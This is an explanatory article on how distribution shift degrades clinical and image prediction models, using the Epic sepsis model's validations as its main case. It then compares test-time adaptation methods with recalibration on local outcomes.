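# When an AI system should adapt to a new environment and when it should flag the change and defer

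## How a new environment makes a model wrong

A predictive model learns from past cases how inputs, such as a patient's temperature and blood tests, relate to an outcome, such as an infection. The people who deploy the model then rely on that relation for new cases. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Some shift is nearly always present, because hospitals buy new equipment, their patients change, and one model may run in many places at once. When the difference is large enough to matter, a system can adapt to the new conditions, or it can flag the change and leave the decision to someone else. Much of the evidence on that choice comes from sepsis prediction, where outside researchers repeatedly tested a commercial model used in hundreds of hospitals.

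### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, marked by organ failure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model, a form of logistic regression, multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. It calculated a new score every 15 minutes. The weights stayed the same after training, even if conditions in the hospital changed.

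Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested this model on patients from 2018 and 2019. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

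The alerts were less useful than the AUROC might suggest. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations, or roughly 6,900, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the alerted hospitalizations involved sepsis, so about 12% of alerts were correct, and staff would have had to evaluate eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis.

Michigan being a new environment does not explain the whole gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Timing matters because a model can pick up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The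 University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults, in which the model appeared accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment, when clinicians already suspected sepsis.

Comparing hospitals while keeping the model and the definition of sepsis the same shows what the environment contributes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at four US health systems while evaluating the model's successor. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best, a difference about as large as the gap between Michigan's and Epic's figures. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*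 reports an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, multiple health conditions and cancer were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

A hospital's data can differ from a model's training data in several ways, and each harms the model's predictions differently. The data depend on how common each set of inputs *x* is, *p(x)*, and on how likely the outcome *y* is given those inputs, *p(y|x)*. The same data can also be described by how common the outcome is, *p(y)*, and how common each set of inputs is among patients with and without the outcome, *p(x|y)*.

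In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and begins to admit different people. If a 70-year-old with a given set of test results runs the same risk wherever she lives, the relation the model learned still holds. The model then goes wrong mainly on kinds of patients who were rare in its training data, because it has to extrapolate to them.

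Prevalence shift means that *p(y)* changes while *p(x|y)* stays the same: the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases and non-cases look as they did before. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, the incidence of sepsis ran from 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland to 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. Take a model whose predicted risks are exactly right at 2.2% and move it to a hospital at 7.1%. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis go up by the ratio of the two hospitals' baseline odds:

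(0.071 / 0.929) ÷ (0.022 / 0.978) ≈ 3.4

A patient the model scores at 10% risk now has a true risk of about 27%. The order of the patients does not change, because everyone's odds rise by the same factor. In the comparison of nine real hospitals, however, the model's ranking was worse where sepsis was more common, so those hospitals must have differed in more than prevalence.

Concept shift is a change in *p(y|x)* itself, so the same inputs now mean something else. Tests for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks, are a clear example. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* that a positive result on the older tests pointed almost exclusively to a heart attack, while the newer high-sensitivity tests come back positive in a variety of conditions. A model that learned from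 the old tests would overestimate the chance of a heart attack when a new test came back positive.

These kinds of shift are easier to define than to recognise. When the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. Reported mortality among these patients fell at the same time, which suggests that hospitals had started giving the code to milder cases. If so, the relation between a patient's condition and the recorded diagnosis had changed, which is concept shift, although the rise in cases alone would look like prevalence shift. Other changes have little to do with patients. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched its data management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers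 fixed the problem by changing how they fed data into the model.

Finlayson and colleagues group shifts by cause (changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour) rather than by these statistical categories. Grouping by cause is probably more useful to a clinician, who will notice a new scanner long before anyone can estimate a probability. The statistical categories are better for identifying which part of a model's output has gone wrong.

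### Discrimination, calibration and the alert threshold

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, and AUROC measures it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The alert threshold is the score at which the system interrupts someone, which Michigan Medicine set at 6. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Epic's score represents the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. Setting the threshold at 6 therefore amounts to deciding that a 6% risk is worth a nurse's attention, but only if the model is well calibrated.

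A model can have either property without the other. Halving every score leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged, but every predicted risk is now half what it should be, and patients who used to score between 6 and 12 no longer trigger an alert at a threshold of 6. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is right on average, so it is calibrated in the sense above, but it cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones and its AUROC is 0.5. If that average is 7%, the same threshold triggers an alert for every patient.

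Something like the first case turns up in real records. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models on older patient data from two German hospitals and then ran them, unchanged, on later years. The sepsis model at one of them, a community hospital, gave these results at a fixed threshold:

| Year | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Patients alerted |
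|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 0.963 | 11.9% |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 0.964 | 13.1% |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 0.955 | 14.7% |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 0.956 | 17.2% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018 and the model ranked patients almost as well, but the share of patients who triggered an alert had risen by nearly half. Monitoring only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this increase. The researchers think the likely cause is that patient records had grown longer and held more observations. The sepsis model's calibration also shifted, mostly at the higher predicted risks. At the second hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, records grew longer too, but the alert rate stayed near 13%.

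How much the extra alerts matter is debatable. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also calculated the models' net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones using a weight that depends on the threshold, and found no significant difference between years. But at this model's threshold of 2.67%, a false alert subtracts only about one thirty-sixth of what a correct alert adds, so five more false alerts per 100 patients barely change the result. A ward short of nurses might give false alerts more weight. The study also ran the models on old records, so it could not measure how staff would have reacted, and it took each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, which inflates the AUROC.

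A model can also make more errors simply because time has passed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model from 2008 to 2010 applied to intensive care patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. With an alert threshold of 10%, for every 100 admissions, the model would miss one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it did in 2008 to 2010.

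Thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. Even with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each of the four health systems had tuned on its own data, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

The best-known case of a hospital switching off a model because its environment had changed also comes from Michigan. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic model. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to a level that, according to Singh, felt untenable.

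Later papers give different figures for that rise. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, put it at 43%, while Cabanillas Silva and colleagues write that the alert rate more than doubled. Both tie their figure to the shutdown, but the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which describes the shutdown, contains no figure. The numbers come from Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, and are combined figures for 24 hospitals in four health systems, one of which is Michigan.

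Wong and colleagues applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They then compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

- The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. This is the source of "more than double".
- The total number of alerts per day rose from 953 to 1,363, which is the 43%.

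Both figures are right. They differ because the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. Their combined count of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. About two-thirds as many patients, each a little more than twice as likely to trigger an alert, produced 1.43 times as many alerts. The doubling measures how the model's output changed per patient, while the 43% increase measures the change in workload on the wards. Neither figure measures how much alerts rose at Michigan alone.

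Neither figure shows that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that the share of alerts could have risen simply because healthy elective patients stayed away while sicker ones remained, which would be covariate shift. But this cannot fully explain the change, because sending low-risk patients home raises the average risk of those who remain without adding any alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day had to come from patients whose scores had risen or from new arrivals with high scores, and some of those patients may well have been in real danger. More than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

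Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, make a firmer claim. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which would be concept shift. This is plausible, because a fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 often suggested a virus in April 2020, but their letter doesn't measure the change. Whether to call it concept shift also depends on the model's inputs and training data. If the model had taken a COVID-19 test result as an input and had been trained on data that included infected patients, the same wave would have looked more like a change in the mix of patients than a change in what a fever indicates.

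The hospital's AI governing committee, which Singh chaired, did not need to settle any of this before acting. Even accurate alerts can burden overstretched staff, as Wong and colleagues note, and many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. The decision was also reversible. The letter describes decommissioning the model, but Michigan had resumed live alerts from the first version before it moved to the second in late 2024.

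### Four responses

Switching a model off is an emergency measure, and four longer-lasting responses could make it unnecessary. The first, test-time adaptation, updates the model during use. It needs only unlabelled incoming data, an algorithm makes each update under rules its developers wrote in advance, and the update can take effect on the next batch of patients. The second, recalibration, corrects the predicted risks using locally observed outcomes, so it has to wait until enough of them accumulate. For the surgical complications that Davis and colleagues studied, each outcome is known only 30 days after the operation. Analysts can decide on the correction or leave the choice to a statistical test that selects between keeping the current model and several sizes of adjustment. The third, abstention, withholds the prediction on a single case, and deferral also passes that case to a person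 or another system. This requires an estimate of how far to trust the model on that case and a cut-off chosen by the developer or the hospital. It takes effect at once, and the clinician who receives the case makes the decision. The fourth keeps the model fixed until a proposed new version has been tested and a hospital committee, the manufacturer or a regulator has approved it.

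## Adapting to incoming data without labels

The case for test-time adaptation is that a model in new conditions makes errors right away, while the labels that would correct it (the true outcomes or classes) arrive late or never. A phone app that identifies birds, for example, may never receive the correct species. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model has to keep making predictions in the meantime, and that without adaptation it may be too inaccurate to serve its purpose. Retraining may also be impossible, because developers often distribute a model without its training data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit.

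Waiting for labels before adapting can do harm, as it did in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) describes how software read vote counts from phone photographs taken at polling stations. Differences in cameras and lighting led it to misread digits, and the wrong totals caused political turmoil. Correct labels could only have come from people reading the photographs, which is the work the software was meant to save.

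Unlabelled inputs carry information about new conditions. A batch of unusually dark photographs is evidence that the lighting has changed, whatever the photographs show. A model's confidence is also informative. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, a model's more confident predictions were more often correct, and that heavier corruption made it less confident.

### How the methods work

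The simplest method changes how a network scales its internal signals. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which process each feature *x* (a number the network computes from the image) in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An ordinary model keeps using the μ and σ of its training data. If fog lowers the contrast of every image, the features' statistics move away from those values, and later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. To correct this, the model can discard the stored μ and σ and compute new ones from each incoming batch. This involves no learning, and nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

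Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds learning. It tries to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where *p(c)* is the probability the model gives to class *c*. For each batch, Tent re-estimates μ and σ, outputs its predictions, and then moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The new values take effect on the next batch. They make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all of the parameters instead, the model never did better than with no adaptation.

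If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.61. Moving the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the entropy to 0.33 even if the favoured class is wrong, because entropy doesn't depend on the true class. Log loss does, since this standard penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The same change lowers the log loss from 0.36 to 0.11 when the favoured class is right but raises it from 1.20 to 2.30 when it is wrong, so it reduces the average log loss only if the favoured class is right in more than about 81% of such cases.

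Sharpening a prediction in this way can't improve accuracy by itself, because the most probable class stays the same. Accuracy improves because all images share the same γ and β, so an adjustment that makes the model more confident about clear images also shifts its predictions for ambiguous ones and corrects some of them.

Pseudo-labelling is a closely related method in which the model treats its own confident predictions as true labels and trains on them. In a common variant, a "student" copy of the model learns from the predictions of a "teacher" copy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Any of these methods can also reset the model to its original weights after a set number of updates.

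### Gains on image benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, three sets of test images degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. In 2020, Tent cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. Re-estimating μ and σ alone lowered it to 17.3%, so nearly 90% of the reduction came from the step that involves no learning. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate averaged 44.0% across all severities, compared with 47.4% for the best method that made models more robust during training.

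Later methods went further. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, collected error rates for models that work through all 15 corruptions in turn, at the highest severity and without a reset:

| Benchmark | Classes | No adaptation | Tent | Best method on a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 43.5% | 20.7% | 13.9% |
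| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 46.5% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 82.0% | 62.5% | 54.8% |

These gains are large, but they come from a narrow kind of problem. Maharana and colleagues note that the benchmarks contain only covariate shift, in a fixed order, with no new classes. In 2020, Tent did not improve accuracy on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images differ from the original test sets only in natural, unknown ways. On a harder change, from plain handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

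Newer methods do better on some images without artificial corruption. *IMSE* (2026) reports that its method raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, from 57.2% to 69.8% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. Tent reached 61.3%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers reliably mislabel, IMSE raised accuracy from 31.1% to 54.8%.

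### Medical images and language models

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, tested adaptation on four medical datasets, each time moving a model to a hospital, organ or data source absent from its training. They compared Tent with their own method, DSBR (distribution shift bias reduction). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. The figures are for convolutional networks:

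| Images | Balanced accuracy: none / Tent / DSBR | AUROC: none / Tent / DSBR |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, five hospitals | 87.4% / 87.9% / 96.5% | 0.970 / 0.939 / 0.988 |
| Tumour tissue, four organs | 86.6% / 88.5% / 89.9% | 0.941 / 0.945 / 0.939 |
| Mammograms | 59.4% / 58.8% / 62.7% | 0.613 / 0.611 / 0.626 |
| Brain MRI | 42.9% / 44.3% / 44.0% | 0.700 / 0.678 / 0.681 |

Accuracy improves substantially on breast tissue and modestly on the other datasets. AUROC hardly changes, and no method Nielen and colleagues tested raised its average across the four datasets by more than one percentage point. They attribute this to entropy minimisation, which makes predictions more certain even when they are wrong, and so can worsen the ranking of cases. This is a serious concern for a hospital, because if a model classifies better without ranking cases better, moving the cut-off on the original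 scores might have achieved part of the same gain.

Maharana and colleagues describe TTRL, a method for language models that samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving it. TTRL produced strong gains on mathematics benchmarks. As with pseudo-labels, though, if most of the samples share a mistake, the training reinforces it. Tests of TTRL and similar methods have covered only one kind of task at a time, whereas a deployed model may get a mathematics problem, then a programming task, then a question about chemistry. Many users can also access a model only through a commercial interface, which doesn't let them update its parameters.

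### Collapse onto a few classes

The best-known failure of entropy minimisation is that the model gives almost every input the same label. Nielen and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on slides from one hospital and moved it to another, where 49.6% of the images were normal. The model labelled 85.0% of all the images normal before adaptation and 100% after entropy minimisation. On ImageNet-C, a model labelled 25.5% of images with thick fog "geyser", when the true share was 0.2%. After adaptation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser".

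In their explanation, a trained network places images of the same class close together in its internal representation, and a fixed boundary separates the classes. Before any adaptation, the shift moves some tumour images across the boundary into the region for normal tissue. Entropy minimisation then pulls images with the same assigned label closer together. It also pulls doubtful images towards the larger group, which makes that group larger still at the next update.

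Earlier methods tried to keep bad examples out of the updates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two, EATA and SAR. EATA learns only from predictions whose entropy is below a fixed threshold. SAR does the same, but also steers the model towards settings where small changes in the parameters barely affect the entropy. SAR's inventors blamed collapse on a few images that cause very large updates. Nielen and colleagues tested this by grouping images by the size of the update each would cause and adapting on each group separately. The groups did about equally well, so the large updates seem to be a symptom of collapse, not its cause. They think filtering works because uncertain images lie near the boundary, where many of the misplaced images are. But filtering discards data, and medical datasets are often small.

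DSBR keeps every image and changes the weights. It multiplies each image's entropy by

1 / (K × P(k))

where *K* is the number of classes and *P(k)* is the share of recent images that the model assigned to class *k*. In the tumour example, each "normal" image gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.59 and each "tumour" image a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.15) ≈ 3.33, so the two groups count equally in the update. Tent fell to chance level on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, which its average of 87.9% conceals. DSBR did not collapse on any of them.

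The weights depend on predicted classes, though, and the method cannot distinguish a class the model underpredicts because of the shift from one that is truly rare. If 5% of patients have a disease and the model correctly flags 5%, each flagged case gets 19 times the weight of the others, and a few false alarms could skew the update. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of *P(k)* may get worse when classes arrive unevenly. When they fed a vision transformer long runs of one class after another, DSBR's default setting reached 42.2% accuracy, below Tent's 53.0%. Averaging *P(k)* over a longer period raised it to 56.2%, but choosing that setting requires knowing in advance that the stream is uneven.

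### Uneven streams, mixed conditions and unknown classes

Real inputs seldom arrive in random order. A security camera may record the same few objects all morning. The mean and standard deviation of a batch of its images then depend on those objects as much as on the lighting, so normalising by them removes information the model needs. Entropy minimisation makes this worse by shifting the shared parameters towards whichever class is currently common.

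One remedy, RoTTA, stores recent images in a memory that holds similar numbers from each class, but without labels it has to sort them by predicted class. Danilowski and colleagues found that one unadapted network labelled a disproportionate number of noisy images "frog", and a memory filled by that network would contain many images wrongly labelled as frogs. Storing images also gives up some of the privacy that made adaptation attractive.

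Accuracy can vary widely when the data stream is uneven. In tests by Nielen and colleagues, the ROID method fell from 46.8% to 2.7% accuracy on a convolutional network when the classes came in long runs, but reached 86.4% on a vision transformer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that, even with the best settings and a suitable model, existing methods did poorly when class frequencies changed or when a feature that had accompanied one class in training accompanied another in use.

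Adapting to a mixture of conditions is difficult because the same update has to work for all of them. Danilowski and colleagues adapted models to images with several different corruptions, then froze the models, as a phone might to save power. No method improved accuracy significantly on CIFAR-10-C. SHOT, which groups similar images and gives each group a pseudo-label, made the model worse because images with different corruptions ended up in the same groups. In a newer result, DSBR raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 31.4% to 43.0% on ImageNet-C with all 15 corruptions mixed, although that model kept adapting throughout.

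Inputs that belong to no known class cause a subtler problem. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, gave a model an equal mix of images of familiar objects and images of house numbers, for which it had no class. Tent raised accuracy on the familiar objects from 81.7% to 85.3%. But it also made the model more confident about the house numbers, so the AUROC for using confidence to separate familiar from unfamiliar images fell from 0.78 to 0.70. For a system that hands unfamiliar cases to a person, the gain in accuracy isn't worth the reduced ability to recognize those cases.

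A method called UniEnt, which raises entropy on inputs that look unfamiliar and lowers it on the rest, increased that AUROC to 0.87 with almost the same accuracy. But at the cut-off that best balanced the two aims, it rejected 90% of the house numbers and correctly answered only 65% of the familiar images, compared with 85% when it rejected nothing. Li and Shelhamer also found that results depended heavily on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody controls in practice.

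### Small batches

Estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ are fairly stable with a batch of 200 images, but with a batch of four they depend mostly on which images happened to arrive. Maharana and colleagues put the usual minimum batch size for methods based on normalisation at 64, so these methods don't suit a radiologist who reads one scan at a time.

Developers can avoid the problem by building networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single image, but they lose the large gain that came from re-estimating batch statistics. Nielen and colleagues found that on such a network, Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 31.4% to 32.2%, and lowered it to 30.8% with one image per batch. DeYO, a method that also checks whether a prediction depends on the shapes in the image, reached 43.9% with single images. ROID dropped to 0.1%, the accuracy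 expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Adaptation also works poorly when few images are available in total. Danilowski and colleagues adapted a network that classified 26.9% of noisy CIFAR-10-C images correctly. With 64 images or fewer, no method helped much. SHOT reached about 47% after 256 images and 74% after 8,192. They also found that the usual test, which scores a method on the same images it adapted to, overstates its accuracy. After adapting to 128 images, SHOT scored 45% on those images but 37% on the full set from the same conditions.

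### Long runs

An adapting model learns from its own predictions, so an error in one update can produce more errors in the next, and short tests don't reveal this. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) used streams of 7.5 million images, ten times the length of the usual ImageNet-C sequence, in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. At medium difficulty, the unadapted model was right 17.3% of the time. Six of the seven learning methods tested ended up below that, with Tent at 1.4%. Re-estimating the normalization mean and standard deviation for each batch, without carrying anything over from earlier batches, kept accuracy steady at 27.9%.

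Differences in sequence length may also explain a conflict in the published figures. Maharana and colleagues list Tent's error on ImageNet-C as 62.5%, far better than no adaptation, while Press and colleagues measured 84.4%, slightly worse than no adaptation. Both sequences ran through 15 corruptions without a reset, but the first figure comes from a compilation of other publications, some of which may have used fewer images.

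Of the seven methods, only EATA, which penalises large departures from the model's original weights, beat the unadapted model on the convolutional network, reaching 35.4%. On a vision transformer, EATA fell below the unadapted model, at 38.5% against 42.0%. Press and colleagues proposed a cruder method, RDumb, which adapts as usual but restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It reached 38.9% on the convolutional network and 50.2% on the transformer.

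A reset also discards useful adaptation, and resets at fixed intervals are not timed to changes in conditions. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, which adapts without resets, had lower error than RDumb at every reset frequency tested. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) kept the resets but triggered them when the model's predictions drifted, and gained two to three percentage points. Such a trigger is a simple alarm for failing adaptation, but its threshold is another setting to choose.

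*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows why a slowly changing teacher only delays the student's decline, although many researchers expected it to keep the student stable. After each update, the teacher's new weights are β times its old weights plus (1 − β) times the student's, where β is usually 0.999 (this β is unrelated to the shift in the normalisation layers). After *n* updates, the original weights make up a share βⁿ of the teacher. With β at 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past versions of the student, including their errors.

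When the ImageNet-C sequence was repeated 20 times with one common training objective, accuracy averaged 7.9% with a moving teacher, 31.3% with a teacher whose weights never changed, and 18.0% for the unadapted model. With another method, an even slower-moving teacher (β = 0.9999) beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. Maharana and colleagues recommend teacher-student methods as the default where memory allows. They report that one such method, CoTTA, stayed stable over repeated rounds of CIFAR-10-C. Given the longer tests, that advice looks safe only with a fixed teacher or some other anchor to the original model. However, a fixed teacher never gets better at the new conditions, so the student has little to learn from it where the original model is badly wrong.

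### Tuning that needs labels

All of these methods have settings, such as the size of each update and the number of updates per batch. Zhao and colleagues varied these two for Tent on noisy CIFAR-10-C images, and accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%. Without labels, an operator can't measure the accuracy that a given setting produces. Low entropy doesn't show that the setting works, because a collapsed model also has very low entropy.

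Even when Zhao and colleagues let the algorithm use the true labels to stop adapting at the best point on every batch, performance on later batches suffered. The version of the model that does best on the current images can be a poor starting point for the next ones.

Researchers usually choose settings on labelled examples of other corruptions. Press and colleagues picked their interval of 1,000 updates this way. This can work. Li and Shelhamer found that tuning on four held-out corruptions gave the same confidence thresholds as tuning on the test corruptions. But all of those corruptions came from the same family of artificial distortions. A hospital has no labelled cases from the scanner it will buy next year. To find out whether a setting helps on the new scanner, someone has to label cases from it, and the hospital can then also use those labels to correct the model directly.

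## Recalibrating with local outcomes

Once a hospital knows what happened to some of its patients, it can check whether the predicted outcome occurred in about 30% of those given a 30% risk. APACHE III-j, a model built on US data, overestimated the risk of death in Japanese intensive care units more than twofold, and its predictions improved after researchers recalibrated it on Japanese patients. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) cites this case along with QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk whose developers recalibrate it every year as smoking habits, ages and disease rates change.

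The argument for updating each site's model separately depends on how much sites differ, especially in how common sepsis is. Local outcomes let analysts measure whether an update helped, which they can't do during test-time adaptation. The correction may be just one or two numbers, which a hospital committee can read, question and reverse. However, analysts have to wait for outcomes, and the wait can be long at a small hospital. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of reporting guidelines, repeats an older rule that researchers should measure a model's performance on the new data before changing it.

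### From one number to the whole model

The possible updates are easiest to see in logistic regression, the method behind the first Epic model:

Z₀ = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z₀))

Z₀ is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, α is the intercept, and the βs are the coefficients, or weights, of the inputs. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes three updates of increasing size, all smaller than full retraining.

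| Update | New log odds | Values to estimate | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a + Z₀ | 1 | No |
| Intercept and slope | a + bZ₀ | 2 | No |
| Refitted coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ | p + 1 | Yes |
| Full retraining | Any form, with any inputs | All of them | Yes |

An intercept update adds the same amount, *a*, to every patient's log odds, so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate of the outcome. Suppose that prevalence falls from 10% to 3% and nothing else changes. Then

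a = ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −1.28

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying the odds by e^(−1.28), about 0.28, gives odds of 0.12 and a corrected risk of about 10.7%.

This update needs less data than any other because it involves estimating only one number, but it still needs outcome data. Among 1,000 patients at the new prevalence, about 30 would have the outcome, so chance alone could put the corrected risk for this patient anywhere from roughly 8% to 15%.

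Analysts should estimate *a* from the predictions and outcomes of individual patients, because comparing two prevalences can mislead. Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model of death after traumatic brain injury to new patients, of whom 34% died within six months, compared with 24% in the original data. The intercept needed almost no change (−0.01), because the model's inputs already accounted for the higher risk. They also applied a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm). Indolent cancers made up 20% of cases among the hospital patients in the original data and 49% among men in a screening programme. The difference in prevalence alone would imply an intercept change of about 1.37, but the change that fitted the data was 2.58, so the two groups must have differed in other ways too.

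A slope update corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model*, predicted death within 28 days of septic shock from a single ratio of blood lactate to blood pressure. They built the model on 320 patients in Nanjing and tested it on 962 in a US database, where the best correction was

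new log odds = −0.335 + 0.830 × Z₀

This formula leaves a predicted risk of 10% at about 10% but lowers 60% to 50%, which changing the intercept alone could not do. But even with 250 deaths in the US data, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.59 to 1.11, so the data don't rule out a slope of 1, which would need no correction.

Neither update can repair a poor ranking, because both keep the patients in the same order (as long as the slope is positive). In the prostate example, the AUROC was 0.75 before and after. Recalibration is enough when the ranking is already good. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy whose AUROC was 0.71 on the original patients and 0.72 on patients elsewhere. However, its intercept was 1.04 too high at the new site, so a predicted 50% should have been about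 26%.

An intercept update does harm if the meaning of only one input has changed. With the high-sensitivity troponin tests described earlier, a heart attack model overestimates risk for patients who test positive. Lowering the intercept would correct the average by underestimating the risk of everyone who tests negative. An analyst has to re-estimate the troponin coefficient to fix the error.

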